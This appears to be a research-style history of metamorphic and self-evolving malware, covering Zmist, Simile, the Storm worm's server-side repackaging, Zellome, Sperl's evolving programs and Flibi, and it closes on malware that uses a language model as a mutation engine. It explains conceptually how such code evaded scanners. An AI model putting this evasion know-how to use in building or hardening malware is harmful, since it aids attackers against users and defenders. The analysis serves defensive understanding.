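The Russian virus writer Zombie released Zmist, sometimes called Mistfall after its engine, in his own magazine in early 2001. In *Zmist Opportunities*, Ferrie and Ször (2001) called it one of the most complex viruses ever written in machine code. Its main novelty was that it took a program apart into individual instructions, moved some of them aside, put its own code in the gaps and rebuilt the program. An ordinary virus instead attaches itself in one piece, often at the end of the file, and changes the program's starting point so that the virus runs first.

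Rebuilding a program is difficult because its parts refer to each other by position. Inserting code disrupts these references, much as adding a page to a book disrupts its cross-references. Every later page number changes, and when "see page 99" becomes "see page 100", the extra digit may push a line onto the next page and change more numbers. Zmist corrected the references repeatedly until nothing moved. Ferrie and Ször saw no crashes in their test infections and wrote that nobody, including Zombie, had expected this to work.

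Zmist did not change the entry point of the program it infected, so it ran only if the program happened to reach the virus's code. In some infected programs it never ran. Those copies were hard to find, but they did not infect other programs.

In one case out of ten, Zmist inserted jumps between a program's instructions, each leading to the next instruction, but did not infect the program. A scanner that treated those jumps as a sign of Zmist would therefore have flagged some uninfected programs.

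### Simile's rewriting cycle

Simile appeared in March 2002 in the virus writers' magazine *29A*. Its author, who used the name The Mental Driller, called it MetaPHOR, and some antivirus companies called it Etap. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) puts the virus's source code at about 14,000 lines, with the engine making up about 90%. Beaucamps gives 11,000 lines and 70%. His references to the source run past line 16,000, so the 11,000 lines are probably the engine alone. He also counts the routine that creates decryptors separately, as another 10%, which accounts for part of the difference between the percentages.

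Perriot and colleagues divide the engine's work into five steps. Simile first translates its machine code into an intermediate form, a smaller and more regular notation that the virus's author devised. It then removes padding and replaces roundabout sequences of instructions with direct ones. Next it cuts the code into blocks and shuffles them, adding jumps so that they still run in the right order. After that it adds new padding and roundabout sequences, and finally it translates everything back into machine code for the next file.

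The slips of paper from the first section illustrate the cycle. A writer who receives the slip "15 − 3 + 1 − 1" first reduces it to 12, then writes "2 + 6 + 6 − 2" on the next slip. A writer who skipped the first step would have to add to the old sum, and each slip would be longer than the last.

Simile needs the simplifying step for the same reason. Its first generation was about 32 KB long. If each generation lengthened the code by half and never shortened it, the virus would reach about 1.8 MB after ten generations and more than 100 MB after twenty. According to Perriot and colleagues, most early metamorphic viruses could only expand. Beaucamps explains that Simile's simplifying rules are exactly its expansion rules in reverse, so each generation can undo what earlier ones added.

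The intermediate form also made the virus easier to adapt, because it did not depend on a particular processor or operating system. By June 2002, Simile could infect Linux programs as well as Windows ones, according to Virus Bulletin's *As complex as Euler's formula* (2002).

A virus that has to simplify its own code can only use disguises it can remove. Beaucamps found Simile's rewriting rules fairly simple for this reason. In *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, Lakhotia, Kapoor and Uday (2005) argued that every metamorphic virus must be able to analyse its own code, and that defenders could exploit this with "reverse morphers", programs that undo the changes.

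### What a copy inherits

Simile builds each copy from its parent's code, so a copy could in principle inherit its parent's form. Something similar seems to have happened in Win32/Evol, a metamorphic virus from July 2000. Ször and Ferrie report that search strings based on certain constant values in its code stopped working after the third generation. The changes evidently accumulated over a few generations, so a copy would have been more like its parent than like a distant relative.

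Simile's simplifying step removes most of this resemblance. Beaucamps writes that the simplified code is roughly the same from one generation to the next. If so, a parent's padding and roundabout sequences disappear before the engine generates new ones, and the copy resembles its parent hardly more than it resembles any other copy. Perriot and colleagues remark that Simile can "shrink to different forms", which suggests that some differences survive, but they did not compare parents with their offspring. Beaucamps worked through the rules, and his account makes it more likely that copies inherited little of their parent's form.

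Copies of Zmist made on the same machine probably had more in common, because the engine rewrote the body once for each machine it infected, not once for each file. These copies would have shared a version of the body even though their decryptors differed. Ferrie and Ször do not discuss how much of that version remained after the next rewriting.

Simile's author did give it some traits that its copies inherit. Beaucamps describes 24 numbers in the code, which he calls genes, that set the odds of certain choices, such as whether the virus encrypts its body, where it places itself in a file and what share of files it infects. Each choice slightly changes the corresponding number. After the virus encrypts its body, for example, it is a little more likely to do so next time, and its copies inherit the new number.

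Beaucamps imagines an antivirus program that easily detects encrypted copies of Simile but misses unencrypted ones. Most of the survivors would then descend from unencrypted copies and would tend not to encrypt. Suppose two lineages start out equally common, and one encrypts 90% of its copies while the other encrypts 10%. If the scanner removes every encrypted copy, the second lineage is nine times as common as the first after one round and 81 times as common after two. The Mutation Engine's unencrypted copies, by contrast, did not pass on a tendency to stay unencrypted.

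This would be selection by detection, and it satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions, but Beaucamps presents it as a thought experiment. It would also be hard to confirm from samples. Each choice to encrypt or not makes the same choice more likely next time, so a lineage can drift towards nearly always or nearly never encrypting, even on machines with no antivirus software. Beaucamps correctly takes a strong tendency to encrypt as a sign that most of a copy's ancestors encrypted and survived, but they may have survived because no scanner was present. To tell selection from drift, an analyst would have to compare copies that spread past a scanner with copies that spread without one.

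The gene for the share of files to infect could also change even without a scanner. The virus initially skipped half the files it found. Copies that skipped fewer would leave more offspring, so selection could favour them unless the extra infections made users suspicious.

Even if scanners did change Simile's genes, they could only make some of its author's options more common than others. In *Flibi night*, Ferrie (2011) calls this weighting of programmed traits "a kind of evolution" but points out that it cannot produce new behaviours. The Mental Driller wrote the encrypted and unencrypted options and the genes that determine which one is used.

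### How scanners detected them, and how far they spread

A scanner cannot detect viruses like these with a reasonable number of search strings, so Ször and Ferrie describe several other methods. One is to look for files in which a part takes up much more space in memory than on disk. An encrypted copy of Zmist had this mismatch because it reserved at least 32 KB of extra memory for its decrypted body. Legitimate compressed programs often have it too, so this method alone causes false alarms.

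Another method is to split the program into instructions, ignore the padding and check whether the remaining instructions appear in the expected order. Splitting matters because the bytes of one instruction can occur by chance inside another, much as the word "rat" occurs in "separate". Ször and Ferrie thought this method made Zmist comparatively easy to detect.

Emulators were still useful, but scanner makers had to use them differently. Evol, for example, hid its constant data by assembling it from pieces that varied between copies, but it had to pass the finished data to Windows to use a service such as opening a file. An emulator that stopped at those moments could find the data in memory, however the virus had assembled it.

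These methods took time. Ször and Ferrie estimated that detecting a single virus known only from researchers' collections could easily slow scanning by 5% to 15%. If ten such viruses each added that much, a scan would take 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

Simile caused more trouble. In some copies, a random choice at the start determined whether the decryptor unscrambled the body or exited, so running it in an emulator might reveal nothing suspicious. Perriot and colleagues found it very difficult to reach complete accuracy by testing scanners on samples, and considered close analysis of the virus's code essential. They added that even human experts struggled to tell whether a sample was a known variant or a new one. This makes it harder to judge from samples which copies descend from which.

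The simplifying step again worked against the virus. Simile reduced itself to roughly the same form each time it ran, which gave it something close to the constant body that metamorphism was meant to eliminate. Beaucamps therefore concluded that a scanner monitoring memory could recognise that form.

Beaucamps notes that Simile also had no protection against behavioural analysis except during decryption. The virus did vary some details of how it ran, such as where it kept its data in memory and the order in which it decrypted its body, so a detector that relied on those details might have caught one copy and missed another. But every copy still infected files in much the same way.

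Perriot and colleagues described a minor outbreak of Simile. Antivirus companies received samples from several large corporations in Spain, and the virus appeared on a preliminary supplement to the April 2002 WildList, a list of viruses found on ordinary users' machines. Ferrie and Ször based their account of Zmist on test infections and reported no outbreak.

Besides detection, the difficulty of writing these viruses probably helped keep them rare. Simile was so complex that it accidentally destroyed some of the files it tried to infect. Another writer produced a third variant but understood the code so poorly that the variant's message rarely displayed correctly. In 2007, Beaucamps observed that there were few metamorphic viruses and that most had serious bugs or design flaws. He thought the difficulty of the technique discouraged most malware authors, but he warned against dismissing the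 threat because more patient authors could quickly overtake the defenders.

### Whether any virus is undetectable

Zombie's magazine included an article called "Undetectable Virus Technology". Shortly before, at Virus Bulletin's 2000 conference, Chess and his IBM colleague Steve White had presented a proof that an undetectable virus was possible in theory. Their work extended a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen.

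In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects others by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", so his definition already covered viruses that change. He also showed that detecting viruses is undecidable, so no detector can give the right answer for every possible program.

The proof turns the detector against itself, an idea Cohen (1984) had already set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. Suppose a detector never errs. An opponent can then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector declares it clean. Either verdict is wrong, because the program infects others if it is declared clean and infects nothing if it is declared a virus.

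This does not make any particular virus undetectable. The opponent designed the program to defeat one detector, but a different detector can recognise it, for example by searching for a signature taken from it. The theorem rules out only detectors that never miss a virus and never flag a harmless file. A scanner that flagged every file would never miss a virus, but it would be useless. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, argues that the problem is therefore not hopeless and that defenders should aim for solutions that work well in practice.

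Cohen's proof needs a new virus for each detector, but Chess and White described a single virus that defeats every detector. It has a great many possible copies, each with a slot that can hold any program. A copy runs the program in its slot on itself and stops if the answer is "virus". Otherwise it fills the next copy's slot at random and spreads. For any detector, one possible copy has that detector in its slot, and the detector must be wrong about that copy for the reason Cohen gave.

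The proof shows that such a copy is possible, not that one will ever appear. If the virus filled the slot with random bytes, the chance of reproducing a particular detector just 1,000 bytes long would be about 1 in 10<sup>2408</sup>, so a detector could be wrong about that copy and still recognise every copy that ever appeared.

Error-free detection is possible in principle if the virus's length is limited, but it may not be practical. Beaucamps cites a 2003 proof by Diomidis Spinellis that detecting polymorphic viruses of limited length is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Individual viruses can still be easy to detect, as Zmist was for a scanner that checked the virus's instructions in order.

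Neither Zmist nor Simile had a slot for arbitrary programs. Both produced their copies by fixed rules, which analysts could study. Ferrie and Ször thought that viruses like Zmist would come very close to the theoretical undetectable virus, but they replied "Not this time, Zombie" when Zombie, who wrote Zmist, asked whether it was checkmate.

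## The Storm worm: variants produced on the attacker's server

Zmist and Simile carried their engines inside them, so antivirus companies could take the engines apart and study their rules. The operators of the Storm worm, which began to spread in late 2006, kept their engine on their own servers. Victims downloaded newly changed copies that could not change themselves. Analysts call this server-side polymorphism. Defenders could collect as many of these copies as they liked, but they could not get the engine that produced them.

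Storm turned infected computers into a botnet, a network that its operators controlled remotely and used to send spam and flood websites with traffic. It was named after emails from January 2007 that mentioned a windstorm then crossing Europe, but Sophos' *Storm Worm* traces the malware family back to November 2006. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, by Holz, Steiner and colleagues, found that Storm spread only through emails, often disguised as greeting cards, that tried to get the reader to open an attachment or follow a link. It did not break into machines by itself, as many worms do.

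### How the server changed the copies

Storm's operators used a packer called Tibs. A packer encrypts a finished program and adds a decryptor that restores it when it runs. Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, tracked the files that the servers were handing out and found changes at three speeds:

| What changed | How often |
|---|---|
| The encryption key, and with it most of the bytes in the file | A couple of times an hour |
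| The decryptor's code, but not its method of decryption | Every couple of days |
| The method of decryption | After anything from a week to several months |

The operators could also replace the malware underneath. Storm's body stayed the same until they put a new one on the server, whereas a virus that used the Mutation Engine had a constant body.

A recipient who followed a link in a Storm email got whatever file the server was offering at that moment, not a copy of the program on the machine that had sent the email. Infected machines could also get new files. *Malware storms: a global climate change* (Bureau and Lee, 2007) describes how an infected machine searched a peer-to-peer network, in which computers pass information to each other without a central server. The machine decrypted the search result to get a web address, then downloaded and ran the file it found there.

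### How many variants there were

Contemporary estimates of how often the file changed differ widely. Mathur and Kapoor say about every 15 minutes, and Schneier (2007), in *The Storm Worm*, says about every 30. Holz and colleagues downloaded the program repeatedly from one web server and got a different file every minute. All three figures may be right for different servers or months.

Computerwoche's *RSA* reports more than 40,000 distinct variants. That total depends heavily on how often the operators chose to change the key. A single server would need about 14 months to produce that many at one file every 15 minutes, but four weeks at one a minute.

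More substantial changes were much less common. If the decryptor's code changed every two days, it had fewer than 200 versions in a year. Holz and colleagues provide a way to estimate the number of versions of the underlying program. Storm machines found each other by searching the network for certain identifiers, and each version of the program used 32 of them a day. In October 2007, about 1,000 identifiers were in use each day, which suggests around 30 versions if no two versions shared identifiers.

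Changing the file for each victim has since become normal. OpenText (2025) classified 86.5% of the malware variants it saw in 2024 as unique, which evidently means it saw them on one PC, because it found another 11.6% on a handful of PCs and 1.7% on 11 to 100. The unique share has stayed between 86.2% and 87.5% since 2019. OpenText has a commercial interest in this figure, because it sells PC protection and uses it to argue that businesses need antivirus software that monitors each machine's behaviour.

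The figure also counts variants, not infections. If 865 of 1,000 variants were each on one PC and another variant was on 10,000, most infections would come from a file that a signature could easily catch. We also can't tell from the figure where the changes were made. OpenText attributes them to attackers who make a new version for each infection, but a virus that carries its own engine also leaves a different file on every machine.

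### Detection without the engine

Analysts of Storm had to download their samples from the attacker's servers, whereas researchers who had the Mutation Engine could make their own. Mathur and Kapoor monitored thousands of internet addresses to collect samples, then tested 60 of the samples, gathered over about a month, on 26 scanners. They tested each file as soon as they had downloaded it, using the latest signatures.

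No scanner accurately identified every sample. Most detections came from heuristics, which are general rules about what suspicious files look like and can also flag harmless programs. Detection rates barely changed within a day, however many new files appeared, and were higher on days when the operators had made no significant change. Evidently, changing only the key did little to hide a file from a scanner that already recognised the decryptor.

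A signature for the decryptor's code worked for a day or two, until the code changed. Emulation could work for longer, but Tibs included measures against emulators. Mathur and Kapoor also suggested analysing the encrypted data statistically, without running the decryptor. This would have exploited the fact that Tibs encrypted data in blocks of four bytes through all its changes, but it would have made scanners slower than users would accept.

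Mathur and Kapoor thought a signature should at least detect every sample that the server generated automatically. Without access to the engine, nobody could check whether a signature met that standard, or even tell how much of the process was automatic and how much the operators did by hand. A detector that covered everything the engine could generate might still fail the next time somebody edited the engine.

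### Who did the selecting

Scanners removed copies of Storm from victims' machines, but this had little direct effect on the form of later copies. The attacker's server could keep issuing files with a particular decryptor after a scanner had deleted a copy that used it, and the server did not produce more files like a copy that had stayed hidden for a year. The file on the machine that sent an email might be quite different from the file that infected the recipient's machine, so an advantage in hiding did not pass from one to the other.

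According to Computerwoche, a variant had often stopped circulating by the time a signature for it came out. Replacing every file after 15 minutes, whether or not anyone has detected it, is not selection. Pender (2025), writing for the security company Acronis, reports that malware samples lasted an average of 1.4 days in May 2025 and takes this as a sign of automation. That may well be right, but a short lifetime does not show that samples stopped circulating because they were detected.

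Detection could still shape Storm through the operators' decisions. If they tested 20 new decryptors and scanners recognised 15, they could discard those and build the next few days' files from the other five. Attackers do run such tests, and the developer of PROMPTFLUX later uploaded versions to a scanning service. The published analyses of Storm do not document this practice. The closest evidence is a statement by Iliopoulos and colleagues that Storm's attackers regularly changed a feature of the Tibs layer to make security products less likely to recognise it.

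If the operators did test their packages, they acted much like a plant breeder who exposes wheat seedlings to a fungus and sows seed only from the ones that stay healthy. The fungus determines which seedlings pass, but the breeder sets up the test and decides what to grow next. Both cases also involve a kind of heredity. Every file built with a chosen decryptor contains it, so files issued an hour apart resemble each other more than files issued months apart. But this resemblance comes from the server, since the earlier file played no part in making the later one.

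The comparison with breeding is imperfect, because a breeder has to wait for a resistant plant to appear, whereas Storm's operators could find out what a scanner was recognising and write a replacement for it. That would be engineering in response to detection, as with Conficker. Mathur and Kapoor could not see how the operators worked, so we don't know how much the operators relied on writing changes and how much on choosing among random ones. The decryption method sometimes lasted a week and sometimes months, which suggests that a person decided when to replace it, but not that detection prompted the decision.

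When a virus population changes without anyone choosing the variants, as in Chess's thought experiment about the Dzt virus, nobody has to know that the scanner exists. Failed variants also circulate, at least for a while, so analysts can collect them and compare how well the different forms did. An operator who tests variants in private releases only those that pass, so analysts cannot tell whether the operator wrote one good decryptor or discarded 15 bad ones first.

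### What ended Storm

Microsoft added Storm to its Malicious Software Removal Tool in September 2007. The tool cleaned 274,372 PCs in the first month, according to The Register (2008). Storm had once sent more than 20% of all spam, but by January 2008 its share had fallen to 2%. ITPro's *The Storm botnet is finally dead* reports that the security company Marshal gave Microsoft most of the credit for the botnet's decline.

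Constant repackaging evidently did not protect the copies on those machines, probably because it mainly protected new downloads. A copy already on a PC stayed the same until it fetched a replacement, which gave Microsoft more time to learn to recognise it.

The operators could still recruit new machines. Holz and colleagues counted between 5,000 and 40,000 infected machines online at any one time from December 2007 to early February 2008, with a sharp rise after a wave of Christmas and New Year emails. iTnews' *Storm botnet dies down* gives industry estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers at the peak. These higher estimates include computers that were switched off, and nobody had a reliable way of counting all the infected computers.

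Storm kept shrinking through 2008 and sent its last spam in September. Around then the hosting company Atrivo, which several criminal operations used, went offline. Granneman's *The end of Storm* reposts a Washington Post article by Brian Krebs in which the researcher Joe Stewart says that three of Storm's four control servers were at Atrivo. Losing those servers probably hastened the botnet's end.

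Holz and colleagues had tested another way to cut infected machines off from the operators. They published huge numbers of fake entries under an identifier that Storm machines searched for. Within minutes the operators' entries had almost vanished from ordinary search results, though a more exhaustive search could still find them. The entries came back in ordinary results when the researchers stopped.

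### Stopping the server and stopping the copies

*Storm may finally be over* (Dark Reading, 2008) reports that by October 2008 the remaining infected machines were doing little except checking in with one another. Their copies of Storm could not generate new variants, and with the operators gone there were none to download. A scanner that could detect one of those copies would therefore continue to detect it.

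Even if Dark Avenger had been arrested in 1992, each copy of a virus that used his engine would have kept making new decryptors for as long as it found programs to infect. The same is true of Simile. Defenders against such viruses have to detect everything the engine can produce or clean every infected machine, while those fighting Storm could also go after the people and servers that supplied the variants.

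That option works only if it reaches everyone who has the tools. In April 2010, new malware appeared that closely resembled Storm. Leder (2010), in *A Breeze of Storm*, found that it used the same configuration file, the same format for communicating with its control server, and an encryption method from early versions of Storm's packer. Somebody had evidently kept or obtained the source code and could start producing variants again.

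The tools are harder to eliminate when many criminals share them. In February 2024 police seized servers belonging to LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) to affiliates who carried out the attacks. Police also obtained about 1,000 decryption keys and made several arrests, and later that year Israel arrested one of the developers. OpenText still counted LockBit among the most active ransomware groups, because its affiliates kept attacking with revised versions of the malware.

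## Zellome and Sperl's experiments: programs built to evolve

Storm's operators decided which variants to release. A few programmers tried instead to write programs that would change at random and improve because the better copies survived. Their main obstacle, which Nachenberg described in 1997, was that a random change to machine code usually breaks the program.

### Languages that tolerate mutation

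Machine code for ordinary PCs is fragile partly because its instructions vary in length and nothing marks where one ends. Changing one byte can make the processor misread the bytes after it. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that such code tolerates a fraction of a percent of mutations.

Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in self-copying programs, got around this by designing their own languages. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) describes the first attempt, CoreWorld, a simulated computer that Steen Rasmussen created in 1990. Nearly every copying error in it was fatal. Tom Ray blamed the fact that each instruction was tied to a particular address or value, since independent changes to the two rarely made sense together. In his own system, Tierra (1992), programs navigated by searching for markers instead of using fixed positions, and some evolved into parasites on others.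 Christoph Adami's Avida (1994) separated instructions from their arguments completely. Programs in such systems have evolved complex functions within days, but they run only on a simulated computer.

A mutation is neutral if it leaves a program working as before. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that ideally 10% to 40% of mutations should be neutral for a population to evolve. They cite Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), who compared how different designs affected the rate of evolution in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*. Neutral mutations matter because a useful trait may need several changes, and the program has to survive each one. Suppose a trait needs three changes, none useful alone. If 30% of mutations are neutral, a line of descent has about a 1 in 37 chance of surviving three in a row, compared with 1 in 8 million if only 0.5% are neutral.

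Ordinary software may be less fragile than this suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs and found that on average 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all the program's tests. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. The results held for both source code and assembly language, a readable notation for machine code. But the edits deleted, copied or swapped whole statements or instructions. They never altered the inside of an instruction, as changing a single bit does.

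Schulte and colleagues also showed that neutral changes can bring unplanned benefits. They planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, using tests that did not reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug, although nobody had written the repair or selected for it. A malicious program could in principle gain a protective trait in the same way if it survived enough changes.

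### Zellome

W32/Zellome, an email worm from 2005, contained a genetic algorithm, a procedure that generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones, and alters and combines them until one is good enough. Peter Ferrie and Heather Shannon of Symantec explained in Virus Bulletin that the candidates were formulas for decrypting the worm, not copies of the worm itself. A formula counted as fit if its output came close to the required numbers. The algorithm usually needed 50 to 150 generations to find a formula that worked, which took between five minutes and half a day.

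Scanners therefore had no influence on which formulas survived. The formulas inherited features from one another during a search, but Zellome began a new search for each copy, so its copies did not inherit a decryptor, and neither did the Mutation Engine's.

Iliopoulos and colleagues call Zellome a failed attempt at self-evolving malware. They give no reasons, but they cite Ferrie and Shannon, who give several. Zellome's decryptors were no harder to detect than those of an ordinary polymorphic engine. The search was very slow, and the worm had many bugs. On Windows XP, the first four versions crashed before they could send any email. Ferrie and Shannon concluded that the species was "heading for extinction".

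Ferrie later pointed out that Zellome's algorithm changed only the decryptor and so could not produce new behaviours. Even a faster and more reliable Zellome would therefore not have been an evolving worm. Its polymorphic engine was engineered, although it borrowed its method from evolution.

### Sperl's self-copying programs

In Thomas Sperl's 2010 experiment, whole programs copied themselves, mutated, and either survived or failed. He wrote the first program in a mutation-tolerant language based on ideas from Tierra and Avida. A small translator, itself in machine code, turned this language into instructions a PC could run, so the programs did not need a simulated computer. They ran on a Windows XP machine, where each one copied itself with random errors into its own folder and started the copies.

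Sperl also wrote several programs he called guards. Some cleared error messages and stopped programs that had crashed or become stuck. Another kept the machine stable by ending three-quarters of the programs whenever more than 350 were running.

The first attempt ran into trouble after a few dozen generations because a mutation had damaged the routine that named new files. The affected program kept choosing the same name and starting the same file again. Sperl added a guard that closed these duplicates. He argued that this was real selection and not a restriction on the system, because mutation could still produce such programs but they would no longer spread.

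The next run looked promising, but when Sperl stopped it after several hundred generations and examined the files, they were all identical. A mutation in one program had disabled the step that introduced errors into copies, and that program's descendants had taken over.

A program that lost the ability to mutate had an advantage because all its offspring worked, while most other programs often produced broken ones. If, for example, 60% of the mutating programs' offspring worked, the non-mutating line would grow 1.67 times as fast as the others in each generation. Starting as one program among 350, it would outnumber the rest by nearly 80 to one after 20 generations.

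A population under heavy mutation can also become more tolerant of it. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami describe self-copying programs that adapted to a high mutation rate until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations were neutral. In systems such as Tierra and Avida, the simulated computer can impose mutations from outside, so programs cannot switch them off. Sperl's programs carried out their own mutation, so they could lose the ability to do so. A macro virus could not have lost its copying errors this way, because Word caused them.

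This takeover meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Programs differed in whether they mutated, their copies inherited the difference, and those that did not mutate left more working offspring. Nobody had written the trait that spread. But there was no scanner or other defence, so the trait protected programs only from their own errors. Against a signature scanner, it would probably have been a weakness, because one signature would match every copy.

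### Deleting identical copies

Sperl wanted to study populations that changed, so he added another guard. It picked running programs at random, compared each with all the others, and deleted any identical copies it found.

Each program had a 1 in 59 chance of being picked in each round, so the chance that the guard would detect a group of *n* identical programs was 1 − (58/59)<sup>*n*</sup>. Sperl chose the numbers so that the guard would detect a group of 42 about 51% of the time. By the same formula, it would detect a pair about 3% of the time and a group of 200 about 97% of the time, so a form became more vulnerable as it spread.

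With the new guard in place, Sperl got a population of differing programs instead of a single form. The guard made the ability to mutate an advantage, whereas it had been a handicap in the earlier run. This is the closest experimental counterpart to detection pressure acting on the ability to mutate. Antivirus companies are also more likely to receive a sample of a common variant than of a rare one. A program that cannot vary therefore puts all its descendants at risk at once, while one that varies loses only some of them.

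The evidence is weak, however. Sperl ran the experiment alone on his own programs, without a real scanner, and reported only one long run with the guard. He wrote the guard by hand to prevent the outcome he had seen in the earlier run, so its success is unsurprising. He did not report how often programs that could no longer mutate appeared in the later run, or how long they lasted.

The guard was also much easier to evade than a scanner. It deleted only exact copies, so changing any one byte of the file, even in an unused part, was enough to escape it. To escape a scanner's signature, a copy has to differ in the bytes that the signature matches. Sperl described natural selection in the experiment as "not very strong" and contrasted it with the constant pressure that antivirus scanners put on malware.

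Even if we take the result at face value, the capacity to vary came from Sperl, who programmed it into the first ancestor. The guard could explain only why later generations still had it.

### What had changed after several hundred generations

Sperl compared 100 randomly chosen descendants with the ancestor and found an average of 192 mutations in each. He estimated that 400 to 600 generations had passed, or one lasting mutation every two or three generations. He based his estimate of the generations partly on the number of mutations, so the two figures are not independent.

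The population was also less varied than the average might suggest. Of the mutations Sperl found, 153 were in every file, so a typical program shared about 80% of its mutations with all the others. Evidently the whole sample descended from a fairly recent common ancestor. This may explain why the number of mutations varied so little between files, with a standard deviation of only 4.6, which Sperl had not expected.

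Heredity was easy to see in the files. Sperl compared six of them, counting the positions at which each pair differed. One pair differed at only two positions, while another file differed from each of the rest at between 73 and 81. Descendants of the same recent parent evidently resembled each other more than they resembled distant relatives. The decryptors of copies made with the Mutation Engine had no such resemblance.

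It is less clear whether the mutations achieved anything. Many were in unused parts of the files. Sperl traced two of the others in detail. One had no effect on what the program did, and the other let programs use three more characters, including curly brackets, when naming their offspring. Nobody had written this new behaviour, but it seemed to make no difference to survival.

A mutation can spread through a whole population without being useful. When the guard ended three-quarters of the programs at once, chance could decide which lineages survived, and their neutral mutations survived with them. The spread of the 153 shared mutations therefore doesn't show that selection favoured them.

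Sperl considered the development of new functions the most important open question. He mentioned an experiment in which the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, some 50 to 80 times as many as his programs had. Programs reproduce much faster than bacteria, so Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware could pass through that many generations within weeks. Sperl's run was too short to test whether that would be enough for new functions to develop.

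### Checking the robustness figures

To find out how much his language helped, Sperl compared his programs with *Gloeobacter violaceus*, a self-copying program from 2005 that mutated its machine code directly. He set both to mutate at the same rate throughout the file, ran them for several hundred generations, and counted the mutations that appeared in more than 50 of 2,500 files.

He measures robustness by comparing mutations in working code with those in padding, the unused bytes in a program file. Mutations in padding do no harm, so their number per byte shows how many would survive in working code if none were lethal. He divides the number per byte of working code by this baseline to estimate the share of mutations that the code tolerates.

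For machine code, Sperl found 10 mutations in 683 bytes of code (a density of 0.015) and 284 in 2,229 bytes of padding (0.127), giving a ratio of 0.115. For his own language, he found 81 mutations in 2,084 bytes of code (0.039). He divided this density by 0.092 to get a ratio of 0.424, and concluded that his language was about four times as robust as machine code.

The 0.092 appears to be a mistake. Sperl counted 151 mutations in 2,427 bytes of padding, or 0.062. With that figure, the robustness of his language would be about 0.63, more than five times the figure for machine code. The mistake therefore made his result look weaker than his data suggest.

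The estimates of robustness now cover a wide range:

| Code | Type of change | Share that left the program working |
|---|---|---|
| PC machine code (Iliopoulos and colleagues) | Mutations in general | Fractions of a percent |
| PC machine code (Sperl) | Point mutations | 11.5% |
| 22 ordinary programs (Schulte and colleagues) | Whole statements or instructions deleted, copied or swapped | 36.8% on average |
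| Programs adapted to a high mutation rate (Edlund and Adami) | Mutations in general | Up to 30% in many cases |
| Sperl's language (Sperl) | Point mutations | 42.4% as published, about 63% as recalculated |

These figures are not directly comparable because Schulte and colleagues checked whether each edited program passed its tests, while Sperl counted mutations that had spread through a population. His machine-code figure is also based on only ten mutations. Even if those arose independently, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 5.5% to 21%. Sperl acknowledged that he had little data.

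Sperl's figures support the claim that his language tolerated more mutations than machine code, since the gap is large with either denominator. They fit less well with the idea that 10% to 40% is a clear dividing line. Machine code, at 11.5%, falls just inside that range, yet he called the earlier experiment with it "not very fruitful". Tolerance of mutation may be necessary for this kind of evolution, but mutation must also be able to produce useful changes, and something must select them.

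### The 2011 follow-up

In *Imitation of Life*, Sperl (2011) reported further experiments with an improved version. In one 12-hour run, he recorded every three minutes how far the population had moved from its ancestor. After about seven and a half hours, a mutation appeared that let some programs largely bypass the guard against identical copies.

This may be more important than the 2010 result. The ancestor could mutate from the start, but here a protective trait seems to have arisen by accident, and the programs that had it evaded a rule meant to remove them. Sperl took this as an indication that such programs can get past controls very quickly.

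But Sperl did not take the mutated code apart, which he described as difficult, so he did not find out what had happened. Without that analysis, we can't tell whether the mutation changed the programs in a way that would make a difference against any other detector, or only exposed a flaw in one simple guard. He also didn't show how reliably copies inherited the trait, or repeat the run to see whether something similar would happen again. The case is a promising but undemonstrated example of selected self-protection.

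Another experiment tested whether random code could become active without doing damage. Sperl gave the programs a long stretch of random instructions that they did not normally run. In several descendants, mutation activated part of this code, and the programs still worked. The longest activated part had 33 instructions, and another made an extra request to Windows without crashing the program. These changes in behaviour were not fatal, but Sperl classed them as neutral, and none gave the programs an advantage.

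Sperl doubted that behaviour-based or statistical detection would work well against programs like these, but he tested neither.

### Flibi

Flibi, a virus that appeared in 2011, put the same idea into malware. Sperl's second paper refers to Ferrie's articles about Flibi as analyses of Sperl's own proof-of-concept program and its language. Virus Bulletin (2011) introduced one of these articles by saying Flibi had shown that a virus can carry its own "genetic code", and that mutations in that code can lead to interesting behaviours.

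Ferrie was more impressed by the idea than by Flibi's chances. Its mutations were often lethal because they could damage the parts of a file that Windows needs to run it. He also expected the virus to lose instructions at random until only the bare minimum remained. It might still copy itself, but only to one place on the same drive, and a user would have to start it again by hand. Evolution could thus make Flibi less of a threat. Iliopoulos and colleagues had similarly allowed that evolving malware might become harmless in most cases.

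Ferrie thought Flibi's biggest challenge was survival. A good generic detector, one that recognises a whole family by its common features, could wipe it out before it had mutated beyond recognition. Scanners can drive selection only if some copies escape and pass on their traits. Ferrie reported no outbreak, so there is no evidence of how Flibi would have fared against scanners on users' machines.

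In *Flibi*, Ferrie (2011) examined a later version and found closer parallels with biology but the same main weakness. Every copy still needed a translator in ordinary machine code, and a scanner could use the translator's presence as a clue. The virus's author had tried to disguise the translator, but Ferrie said this complicated detection only a little.

The translator was also the part least able to evolve. It was short, and most of its instructions had no working alternatives, so mutations there were often lethal. Flibi's tolerance of mutation therefore helped little in the code that scanners were most likely to check. However much the rest of a copy changed, its descendants could escape a detector aimed at the translator only if the translator also changed and still worked.

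## PROMPTFLUX and other malware that queries a language model

Flibi's mutations were random, so they often broke the program. A language model can partly account for what the code does when rewriting it, so more of the new versions should work. Malware authors can send code to a model over the internet, which gives them a mutation engine they do not have to write or understand.

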